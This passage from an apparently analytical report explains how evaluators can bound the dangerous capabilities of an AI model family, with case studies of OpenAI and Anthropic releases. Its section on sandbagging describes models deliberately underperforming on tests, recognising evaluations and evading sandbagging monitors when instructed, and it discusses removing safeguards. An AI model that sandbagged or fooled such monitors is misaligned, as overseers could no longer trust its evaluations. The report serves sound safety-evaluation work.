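If the evaluators had screened only the versions with safeguards, they would have wrongly dropped Large for biology. With safeguards on, Medium beats Large on both biology benchmarks (55% against 52%, and 53% against 45%). Without safeguards, Large has the highest score of any variant on the first of these benchmarks.

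### Testing several checkpoints and reporting the highest score

When only a few models in a family are likely to be the most capable, evaluators can run the full test on all of them and report the highest score. This suits checkpoints from late in training, because the last stages may raise some abilities and lower others, so it is hard to predict which checkpoint will do best.

Developers and outside evaluators already do parts of this. SecureBio, for example, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, a scoring rule called pass@12.

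If one checkpoint does best in biology and another in cybersecurity, evaluators can take the highest score in each area. There may be no real model with both scores, but no tested checkpoint scored higher in either area, so the pair is a cautious basis for a ceiling. This method requires no assumption about which checkpoint is strongest. The ceiling covers only the tested checkpoints, so if the developer trains the model further and releases the result, the released model needs its own test or evidence that it is no more capable than those tested.

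The main burden is repeating the full test. Testing five checkpoints one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 100 business days. Testing them in parallel takes less time but needs about five times the computation and many more people to read the transcripts.

Reporting the highest score also causes more false alarms. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70% on such questions, and the threshold is 80% on a 60-question test. One checkpoint would reach the threshold by luck about 6% of the time. If the five results were independent, at least one would reach it about 25% of the time. Checkpoints of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so the real figure would be between 6% and 25%. This error is on the safe side for a ceiling, as with the highest of several effort settings. For a floor, evaluators should report the lowest score.

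### Why a typical member gives no ceiling

About half of the models in a family are at least as capable as the median one, and testing the median model doesn't put an upper bound on how much more capable the others are. Testing the version that most customers use has the same problem.

In the invented example, Large with safeguards and high effort scores 52% on the first biology benchmark, close to the average for the eight variants. Someone who tested only this variant might conclude that every variant scores below 60%, but two others score 66% and 70%. Averaging all eight scores would also hide these two results.

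Evaluators could bound the family's capabilities by testing a weaker member if they knew the most by which the strongest member could exceed it. But they need evidence about the strongest member to set that limit, so they might as well test it. An attacker who can choose among the variants will choose the most useful one, even if few customers use it. A typical member is a better choice for estimating how often ordinary users run into errors.

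### What a random sample shows

Evaluators can learn something about a family without any assumption about order if they choose the members to test at random. Suppose a share *q* of the family exceeds the threshold. If evaluators test *k* randomly chosen members, the chance that none of them exceeds it is at most (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. When that chance is below 5%, a sample with no member above the threshold is strong evidence against a share as large as *q*. The largest share that evaluators can't rule out with 95% confidence is therefore

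*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

| Members tested, none above the threshold | Largest share that could still be above it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If evaluators test ten randomly chosen members and find none above the threshold, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of the family exceeds it. To lower that bound to 5%, they need to test 59 members with the same result. Both figures assume that the test detects every member above the threshold. If it missed one in five, the bound from ten members would rise to 32%.

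The result is slightly better in a small family, because each test covers a larger share of it. If 10 randomly chosen members of a family of 30 all stay below the threshold, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that at most 6 members exceed it. But a ceiling claim requires that no member exceeds it. A random sample of *k* out of 30 misses a single dangerous member with probability (30 − *k*)/30, so evaluators would have to test 29 to have at least a 95% chance of finding it. In the family of eight, a random sample of three variants would miss both high scorers on the first biology benchmark 36% of the time.

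Random sampling is more useful when the claim is about the share of models that have crossed a threshold. For example, a company that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tuned models could test 59 of them to check whether many have. It has to draw the 59 at random from a complete list, because a sample picked to be representative doesn't support the statistical calculation. The result doesn't cover models that customers add later, or show which models are dangerous.

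After choosing the maximal members, evaluators can also check the procedure above by running the full test on a small random sample of the models they left out. If any of these beats the reference model, the screen has failed and they need to look again. If they test ten and none does, up to 26% of the excluded models might still beat it, so the check catches only large errors in the ordering.

### Bracketing in drug testing

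Drug companies face a similar problem when they sell a medicine in several strengths and bottle sizes. They have to show how long it stays stable in every combination, and the tests can run for three years. ICH, an international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, allows them to test fewer combinations under its guideline Q1D, which the European Medicines Agency published as *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002).

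In a *bracketing* design, the company tests only the extremes. The guideline's example has nine combinations of three strengths and three bottle sizes. The company tests the four that pair the lowest or highest strength with the smallest or largest bottle, using three batches of each strength. If the extremes differ in stability, the combinations between them get a shelf life no longer than the least stable extreme's.

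The company must show that the chosen strengths and sizes are the extremes. If both the bottle size and the amount inside vary, it can't assume that the largest and smallest bottles are the extremes. It has to compare properties that affect stability, such as wall thickness and how much water vapour passes through the walls.

The products must also be similar. Bracketing can apply to tablets pressed from different amounts of the same mixture, but generally not to strengths that contain different inactive ingredients (excipients).

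If the company decides not to sell one of the extremes, it can keep testing that product to provide evidence about the ones in between. AI developers can similarly use an unreleased model as the reference model for the smaller ones they release.

In a 2025 draft of a broader guideline, ICH kept bracketing and added a design closer to a ceiling inference. When a product is well understood and its worst case is predictable, the company may test only that case, such as the bottle that lets in the most moisture. The draft also describes statistical claims similar to those from random sampling. With five or more batches, a company can set a shelf life for which it has 95% confidence that at least 95% of batches will meet the limit. This can take far fewer than 59 batches because it assumes batches vary randomly around a common trend. There is little reason to assume the same of a family that mixes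 flagships, small models and specialists. ICH adopted a final version of the guideline in November 2026, according to GMP-Verlag's *Revised ICH Q1 Draft for Consultation*.

### Engine families

American emission rules allow a manufacturer to certify a family of engines after testing one or two of them. Under the general rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Test engine selection* (2023), every configuration in the family must still meet the standards. The manufacturer must use good engineering judgement to pick the configuration most likely to exceed a standard, unless the regulator or a more specific rule determines the choice.

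Under eCFR's *Testing requirements for certification*, manufacturers of heavy-duty engines test the configuration that injects the most fuel per cylinder in each combustion cycle at maximum torque, unless engineering judgement suggests that another is more likely to exceed the emissions limit. Evaluators could similarly test the model trained with the most computation, unless a smaller model has had specialised training.

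Other rules resemble further steps of the procedure for AI models. eCFR's *What testing requirements apply for certification?* requires manufacturers to set an engine's adjustable parameters to the state most likely to exceed the limit, much as evaluators should choose the reasoning effort that gives the highest score. Under eCFR's *What emission testing must I perform for my application for a certificate*, which covers vehicles, manufacturers must consider every exhaust constituent over the vehicle's full useful life. An AI evaluator likewise has to consider every risk area, and the worst model may differ from one area to another.

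Some rules also restrict what a manufacturer may leave untested. Under the greenhouse gas rule in GPO's *Testing requirements for certification* (2014), an untested configuration needed the same emission control hardware as the tested one. The regulator could approve an exception only if the manufacturer showed that leaving out the hardware didn't increase emissions. An equivalent rule for AI models would forbid a developer from releasing a version with fewer safeguards based on a test of the safeguarded one.

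The general rule's use of sales volume would work badly for AI models. J. J. Keller lists the highest sales volume, along with maximum fuelling rates, loads and speeds, as things for manufacturers to consider when they have no other information. Sales volume makes sense for air pollution, because total emissions depend on how many engines are running. It is a poor guide to which AI model could help someone build a weapon, since one copy of a rarely used model may be enough.

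### Whether AI models can meet these conditions

Variants that share weights come closest to meeting the conditions for bounding a family by testing one member. Evaluators can find the highest-scoring variant directly by running a short test at each effort setting. This test is necessary because some models score highest below maximum effort.

Models of different sizes trained on the same data with the same methods may also qualify, but the developer has to show that the largest is the extreme in each risk area. The non-inferiority test described earlier can show this for benchmarks that are easy to run, if the developer has enough questions. The developer also needs evidence that the models rank in the same order on the dangerous task. Parameter counts alone are not enough, just as bottle size alone does not show which bottle is the worst case.

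Models from different generations or with different specialised training are more like drug products with different excipients. Developers shouldn't bracket them, and should test each one that could be the strongest, judging by the screen or the training records.

Drug companies and engine makers can also often explain why their worst case is the worst. For example, the bottle that lets in the most moisture is the worst case for a drug that moisture damages. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how much a given kind of training adds to a model's ability to carry out a particular attack, so AI developers depend on correlations between benchmarks. They should therefore keep more candidates than an engine maker would.

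Engine manufacturers choose which configuration to test, but regulators may select any configuration in the family for their own testing. The rules also provide for tests on production lines and on engines in use. An AI regulator could claim the same right to test any member of a model family, including those the developer left out, which would give developers a stronger reason to choose the right reference model. For a model with public weights, however, the regulator would have to use this right before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

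## From a test result to a bound: elicitation, sampling error and expiry

Passing a test proves that a system has an ability, but a system with that ability may still fail if the test is poor. Bova and colleagues therefore treat a set of tests as an estimate of the least a system can do. In their model, the result is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *r*, the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the danger scale, then a system whose true level is a distance *d* above a threshold will appear to be below it with probability *e*^(−*rd*).

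A system that has only just crossed the threshold will therefore almost always seem below it. The chance of a miss falls to 5% only when *rd* reaches about 3. Evaluators who want a 95% chance of catching a system at the dangerous level must set their alarm 3/*r* below that level. Tests that are twice as sensitive halve that distance.

### Four sources of error

A ceiling claim can go wrong in four ways.

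1. Chance. A model that sometimes succeeds may fail every attempt in a short test.

2. Weak elicitation. Someone with better prompts, tools or training data may get more out of the reference model than the evaluators did.

3. Imperfect ordering. An untested member may be better than the reference model at the dangerous task, even if it passed the comparison on cheaper ones.

4. Differences between the test and real use. A real network may have defenders that a simulated one lacks, which makes the attack harder. But a real attacker can also pick the easiest of many targets and step in when the model gets stuck.

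Running more attempts reduces only the first error. Evaluators need separate evidence about the other three, and they usually have to express it as an allowance added to the measured result.

### An example with 30 attempts

Suppose the reference model attempts a hacking task 30 times and never succeeds. The developer wants to claim that no member of the family succeeds in more than 20% of attempts.

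The calculation is the same as for a random sample of members. If the success rate *p* is 9.5%, the chance of 30 failures in a row is 5%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 9.5%, which looks well below 20%.

The next step is to allow for weak elicitation. Odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are convenient for this because multiplying them never pushes a probability above 100%. A rate of 9.5% corresponds to odds of 0.105. Whether the same test result supports the ceiling depends on how much better elicitation would raise these odds. Doubling them to 0.21 gives a rate of about 17%, which is below the ceiling, but tripling them to 0.315 gives about 24%, which is above it.

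A rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, which is 2.38 times 0.105. For the 20% ceiling to hold, the combined effect of elicitation, ordering and real use must not multiply the odds by more than that factor. If better elicitation doubles the odds and an untested sibling's odds are 1.2 times the reference model's, the combined factor is 2.4 and the rate is 20.1%, just above the ceiling.

More attempts leave more room for these allowances.

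| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Largest increase in the odds that keeps the rate at or below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | None: already above 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.4 times |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.9 times |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.2 times |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 times |

One success in the 30 attempts would raise the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%, and doubling the odds would then raise it to 26%.

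The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 30 attempts were five at each of six tasks, and the model always did the same thing on a given task, the evaluators would have only six independent results, and the limit would be 39%.

A limit on the success rate of one attempt is also a poor guide to a persistent user's chance of success. At a success rate of 9.5% per attempt, someone who tries 20 times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone claiming a ceiling should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

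Even 300 failures can't bound a model's capability if the test is bad. New scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, which multiplied its odds of success by about 47, well beyond anything in the table. If a task requires a tool that the evaluators left out, the model will fail however many attempts it gets.

### How much elicitation raises scores

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements of this kind by estimating how many times as much training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. They called this ratio the *compute-equivalent gain*.

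One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. On those questions, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing the training computation more than 20-fold, and it used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

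Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one, and the models are now very old. But gains of this size show how unequal elicitation can change the ranking of models in a family. If the largest model took three times as much computation to train as the next one, a technique with a fivefold gain, applied only to the smaller model, could put it ahead on the task being tested.

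*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's 2024 finding that elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agentic tasks.

Newer measurements concern the computation a model uses when it runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on five benchmarks, giving them far more tokens than usual. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and submit answers repeatedly.

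| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

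The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the programming benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous.

Hacking is the most worrying case. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. None of those scores is an upper limit for a user who can afford more tokens.

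Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A comparison at a small budget can therefore understate the strongest model's lead over the rest of its family.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, reports that the accuracy of five models in four domains mostly rose at first but then levelled off or fell, partly because the models lost track of answers they had previously got right.

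Some of the disagreement may come from scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved once any submission was correct, so their curves could never fall. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission is right for an upper bound if an attacker can recognise a success, as someone trying to break into a computer usually can.

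Evaluators also have to decide how to divide a large token budget among runs. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), every system improved between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, with diminishing returns. Beyond a certain point, starting fresh sessions helped more than extending the current one. A test that uses only long runs, or only many short ones, may therefore underestimate what a model can do with the same amount of computation.

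The right allowance also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget, but a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work.

### How hard to push the reference model

Let *c(m, e)* be what model *m* can do with elicitation *e*. Evaluators test the reference model *r* with elicitation *e*₁, and users later apply elicitation *e*₂ to an untested member *m*. The ceiling follows from a chain of three inequalities:

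*c(m, e₂)* ≤ *c(r, e₂)* ≤ *c(r, e₁)* ≤ *L*.

The ordering of the models implies that a weaker sibling can do no more than the reference model when both are used with the same methods. The test measures what the reference model did with the evaluators' methods. This result bounds what users can do with the sibling only if the evaluators got at least as much out of the reference model as the users' methods would have. If they didn't, skilled users may get more out of a weaker sibling than the evaluators got out of the reference model.

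Differences in price make this condition harder to meet. Suppose the large model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the small one in 2%, but an attempt with the small model costs a tenth as much. For the price of one attempt with the large model, a user can make ten with the small one, which raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 18%. To account for this, evaluators should give the reference model as many attempts, and as many tokens, as a user could afford with the cheapest model in the family.

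The resources a user could put into elicitation depend on the threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a well-resourced team developing new kinds, for example a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs. Elicitation that matches what the first group could do would be too weak to set an upper bound on what the second could get from the model.

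Developers seldom describe the resources they assume attackers have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework at 75% on this point because the framework links elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but criticises it for not specifying those resources.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% after 10 independent attempts, or 5.8% after 50, at 95% confidence.

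### The safety gap

Removing safeguards is also a form of elicitation. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it adds more to the dangerous capabilities of larger models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They call the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards the *safety gap*.

Their measure multiplies accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by the share of dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones answered up to 95%.

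With safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. If the smallest and largest Llama models both answered 95% of requests without safeguards, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81, respectively. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards widens with size because the larger model has more knowledge. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the safeguards had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

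Testing the released versions of models could mislead someone choosing a reference model. Llama 3.3 70B answered far more of the dangerous requests than its siblings did, even with its safeguards on. Such a test would have made it look more dangerous than the 405B model, which had more knowledge.

The models are old, they come from only two families, and the measure is indirect. A model might answer harmless multiple-choice questions well and still give poor instructions for something dangerous. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also made the models' answers to ordinary questions worse, although another method did not. The results therefore don't give evaluators a correction factor for a safeguarded model's score.

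### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that evaluators classify as medium risk because it underperformed, although its hacking ability poses a very high risk.

In a family, sandbagging can undermine both premises of a ceiling. Suppose the flagship could solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those, while a mid-sized sibling that doesn't sandbag solves 35%. The flagship scores 25%, so evaluators choose the sibling as the reference model. They conclude that no member exceeds 40%, although the flagship can solve 50%.

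Screening with quick benchmarks may not identify the most capable model in a family if that model underperforms on them too. Size and training records help because a model's behaviour in the test can't change them. When a flagship scores below a smaller model trained in the same way, evaluators should find out why before they accept the ranking.

Current models often recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the "xhigh" effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At "max", Astra's rate was 50.6%. These were tests of behaviour, so the rates in capability tests may differ.

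A more capable model isn't always more aware of being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness of being tested than Opus 4.7 or the more capable Mythos, although results from an automated auditing tool suggested the opposite.

There is much less evidence that models sandbag than that they recognise tests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found no instances of sandbagging.

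However, a model can sandbag without being caught. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform strategically, the model could do so in ways that sandbagging monitors missed. This does not show that Astra would sandbag unprompted, but it makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

Anthropic had a grader model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of transcripts. But the grader also has to recognise the behaviour, which is difficult if the tested model doesn't mention its intention.

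A person could also train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform under certain conditions, and another team had to work out which ones and on which tasks. The other models were decoys, because a detection method is also of little use if it flags models that aren't sandbagging.

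Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions may bring out abilities that it is holding back. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the solutions, as with known software flaws. It fails for abilities that exceed any human's, because nobody can write the solutions. An upper bound on such abilities therefore depends partly on the assumption that the model is not holding back, and evaluators should state that assumption.

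### When a bound expires

A bound can stop holding even if nobody changes the tested model. Each of the following events undermines a particular part of the argument for the bound.

| Event | What it undermines | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a member | The order | Compare it with the reference model, and run the full test if it might be stronger |
| Someone fine-tunes a member on related tasks | The order and the elicitation | Run the full test on the fine-tuned model |
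| Users can afford more computation | The elicitation | Repeat the test with a larger budget |
| New tools or scaffolding appear | The elicitation and the match with real use | Repeat the test with them |
| Evaluators find a fault in the test | The measured result | Correct it and recalculate the bound |

Users can get more computation from a new product, such as a "Pro" mode, or from lower prices. If the price of tokens falls by 90%, a user who could afford 50 million tokens can afford 500 million. All ten models in the institute's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, so an upper bound that held at the old price might not hold at the new one.

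Evaluators can turn a margin into a rough expiry date. In the 30-attempt example, the ceiling holds until the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.38. If the other allowances were zero and better tools and cheaper computation doubled the odds every year, the ceiling would last about 15 months. If elicitation and ordering already accounted for a factor of two of that margin, it would last about three months.

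Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports that describe the safety of its models at the time of publication, so a later model needs a new argument. In its industry-wide recommendations, however, Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models, without a new one for each release. This would be a claim about a family defined by a rule, and it would need a stated limit on capability, computation and tools to remain valid as new models joined the category.

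Google DeepMind's safety buffer covers only the time until its next regular round of tests. Signatories to the European Code have separate duties to keep their assessments up to date.

OpenAI's change log for the Astra card includes several of the events in the table. Astra came out on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on two new members of the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents can use far more computation than a single conversation, so a ceiling measured in short sessions wouldn't cover them.

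The policies change too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone who states a bound should therefore give its date, the version of the policy that defined the threshold, the members of the family it covers, and the most computation and the best tools it allows for. For a model with public weights, the bound has to allow for improvements for as long as people are likely to use the model.

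## How developers have carried results from one model to another

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic based several release decisions at least partly on test results from a different model. Each decision depended on an assumption about how the two models compared.

| Release | Claim | Source of the main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Medium risk at most | An earlier checkpoint of o1 | The released version is no more capable |
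| GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | As safe as the standard setting | GPT-5 Thinking | Extra computation changes little |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Doesn't need the ASL-3 safeguards | Haiku 4.5 itself | Little, because Anthropic tested the model directly |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Below the thresholds for automating AI research and developing new weapons | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 is no more capable than they are |
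| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, September and October 2026 | Below the same thresholds | Mainly Claude Opus 5.5 | Both are no more capable than Opus 5.5 |

### o1 and the earlier checkpoint

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, people noticed that it scored worse than its preview version on some of the tests in its system card. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" explained that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which didn't follow instructions as well as the released model. According to Roon, the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

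In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz collected these statements and objected strongly. The card rated o1 as medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. These ratings are upper limits on risk, so the tested version had to be at least as capable as the released one. According to Roon, the released version was more capable.

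Roon's defence was that OpenAI meant these tests to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But testing a weak checkpoint is a bigger problem when certifying safety than when advertising, because the company may miss the dangerous capability it is looking for. In advertising, it would only undersell its product.

The tests may also have missed some of what the checkpoint could do. METR, which ran its own tests of o1, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly. Mowshowitz suspected similar problems in OpenAI's tests for cybersecurity and autonomy.

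OpenAI may still have been right to release the model. Mowshowitz would have been surprised to find o1 at high risk, though not to find it at medium risk in more areas. OpenAI may also have tested the final version without publishing the results. On 11 December, Mowshowitz asked the company which results described the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

OpenAI could have fixed the argument by running a sample of the tasks on both versions and publishing the difference. If the released model had scored 5 points higher than the checkpoint on tests where the checkpoint was 20 points below the level of concern, OpenAI could still have concluded that the released model was below that level.

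### OpenAI's Pro modes

OpenAI's Pro modes raise a similar problem, although they use the same weights as the standard model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as GPT-5 Thinking, the standard reasoning model, in a setting that runs computation in parallel. OpenAI called the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro and didn't repeat those tests on Pro.

This is reasonable for tests of behaviour. For example, GPT-5 Thinking gave acceptable responses to 99.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime. Suppose that Pro generates eight responses and returns one. Even if it returned an unacceptable response whenever it had one, it would fail on at most 4% of those prompts (8 × 0.5%). The true figure would probably be much lower, since there is no obvious reason for Pro to select unacceptable responses over acceptable ones. The 4% limit does not apply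 if Pro combines responses instead of choosing one.

The argument is weaker for capabilities, because the extra computation is meant to raise them. That makes GPT-5 Thinking the weaker model, so its results can't put an upper limit on Pro's capabilities unless there is also a limit on how far ahead Pro could be.

OpenAI judged GPT-5 Thinking to be near its High threshold in biology and noted that parallel computation can improve some scores, so it ran its biology tests on the Pro version as well. It treated the model as High in both settings. Testing Pro separately in such cases is sensible, because the closer the standard model is to a threshold, the less a developer can rely on it as a proxy for Pro.

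Whether a model's score covers its Pro mode also depends on how the test was scored. OpenAI's pass@12 score on hacking challenges counts any success in 12 attempts, so it covers a Pro mode that makes up to 12 attempts of the same kind and returns one. A single-attempt score doesn't, because a model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 94% of the time. A Pro mode that made eight attempts and could always recognise the right answer would therefore score 94%.

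In the same card, the smaller GPT-5 Thinking Mini did better than GPT-5 Thinking on simulated network attacks. OpenAI gave each model 30 attempts at each of five attacks. Without hints, GPT-5 Thinking never succeeded, while Mini succeeded twice at the same attack. That difference could easily be luck, but Mini also did much better when OpenAI supplied a rough plan, and was the first model to complete one of the harder attacks. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5 Thinking's typically shorter solutions.

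OpenAI concluded that no model in the GPT-5 series reached the High capability level in cybersecurity. This conclusion is more convincing because OpenAI tested Mini as well as the larger model. Mini did better, so if OpenAI had tested only the larger model, it would have based the ceiling on the weaker result.

### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* brought wider attention to the Pro modes in March 2026. Mahajan and a co-author criticized OpenAI for publishing a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but no safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the world's best model for several dangerous kinds of work.

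They had noticed the problem by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and saw a large improvement. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They then found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. Their best guess was that it had been the leading model on some biology tasks for at least two months.

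They later corrected the post, noting that Pro modes had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, an earlier OpenAI product, and were probably not separate models. A commenter had the impression that Pro used the same weights as the standard model, with software that generated several lines of reasoning and chose the best. The commenter understood OpenAI's view to be that if its checks show a model is safe even with malicious scaffolding, the model must also be safe with OpenAI's own scaffolding.

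That argument is valid only if the standard model performed at least as well in OpenAI's tests as Pro can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the evaluations give a lower bound on capabilities, and that different scaffolding could bring out more. Sharing weights rules out some differences between Pro and the standard model, but it doesn't show that the tests used enough computation.

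The missing tests may have made little difference to GPT-5.4's classification, because OpenAI already treated the launch as High in biology and GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity. Pro could have contradicted OpenAI's claimed upper limits only by reaching High in AI self-improvement or Critical in another category.

The evidence on self-improvement put the tested models far below OpenAI's High threshold, which it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. In one test, models had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the best score in single attempts was 8.33%. Pro would have had to perform far better than the other models to change the conclusion, so the ceiling probably held. OpenAI could have made this argument explicitly.

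Mahajan and a co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI's rule was to test the Pro version where the standard model was near a threshold, but they had no way to check whether it had followed that rule for GPT-5.4 Pro. They proposed that a team of one to three people outside the AI companies run existing tests on every major model released without a substantial system card.

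Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it thought the difference mattered, which he considers fine in most cases. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31%, GPT-5.5 scored 32%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39%. The Pro setting therefore raised the score more than the new generation did.

Mowshowitz also points out that the comparison omitted GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers can't tell how much the best available system improved between releases. They might attribute the whole rise from 31% to 39% to the new model, although GPT-5.4 Pro may already have scored well above 31%.

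A developer could estimate Pro's lead before running the full test. The commenter suggested approximating Pro by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best response. If this adds 7 points and the standard model is 30 points below the threshold, Pro probably doesn't need a separate test. If the standard model is only 10 points below, the developer should test Pro.

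### Claude Haiku 4.5

In October 2025, Anthropic wanted to know whether its new small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could have AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards, which are lighter than the ASL-3 safeguards on its two most recent larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic couldn't determine this from the larger models' results, because a smaller model may lack a capability that they have.

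Anthropic therefore ran ASL-3 rule-out tests on Haiku 4.5 itself and compared the scores with those of Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 that May.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SeqQA (genetic sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FigQA (scientific figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
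| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved within 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Sonnet 4 doesn't dominate Haiku 4.5, because Haiku scored higher on FigQA, the first virology task, and one part of a test of whether models can evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. If Anthropic had argued only that Sonnet 4 was acceptable and Haiku was no more capable, the argument would have failed on these tasks.

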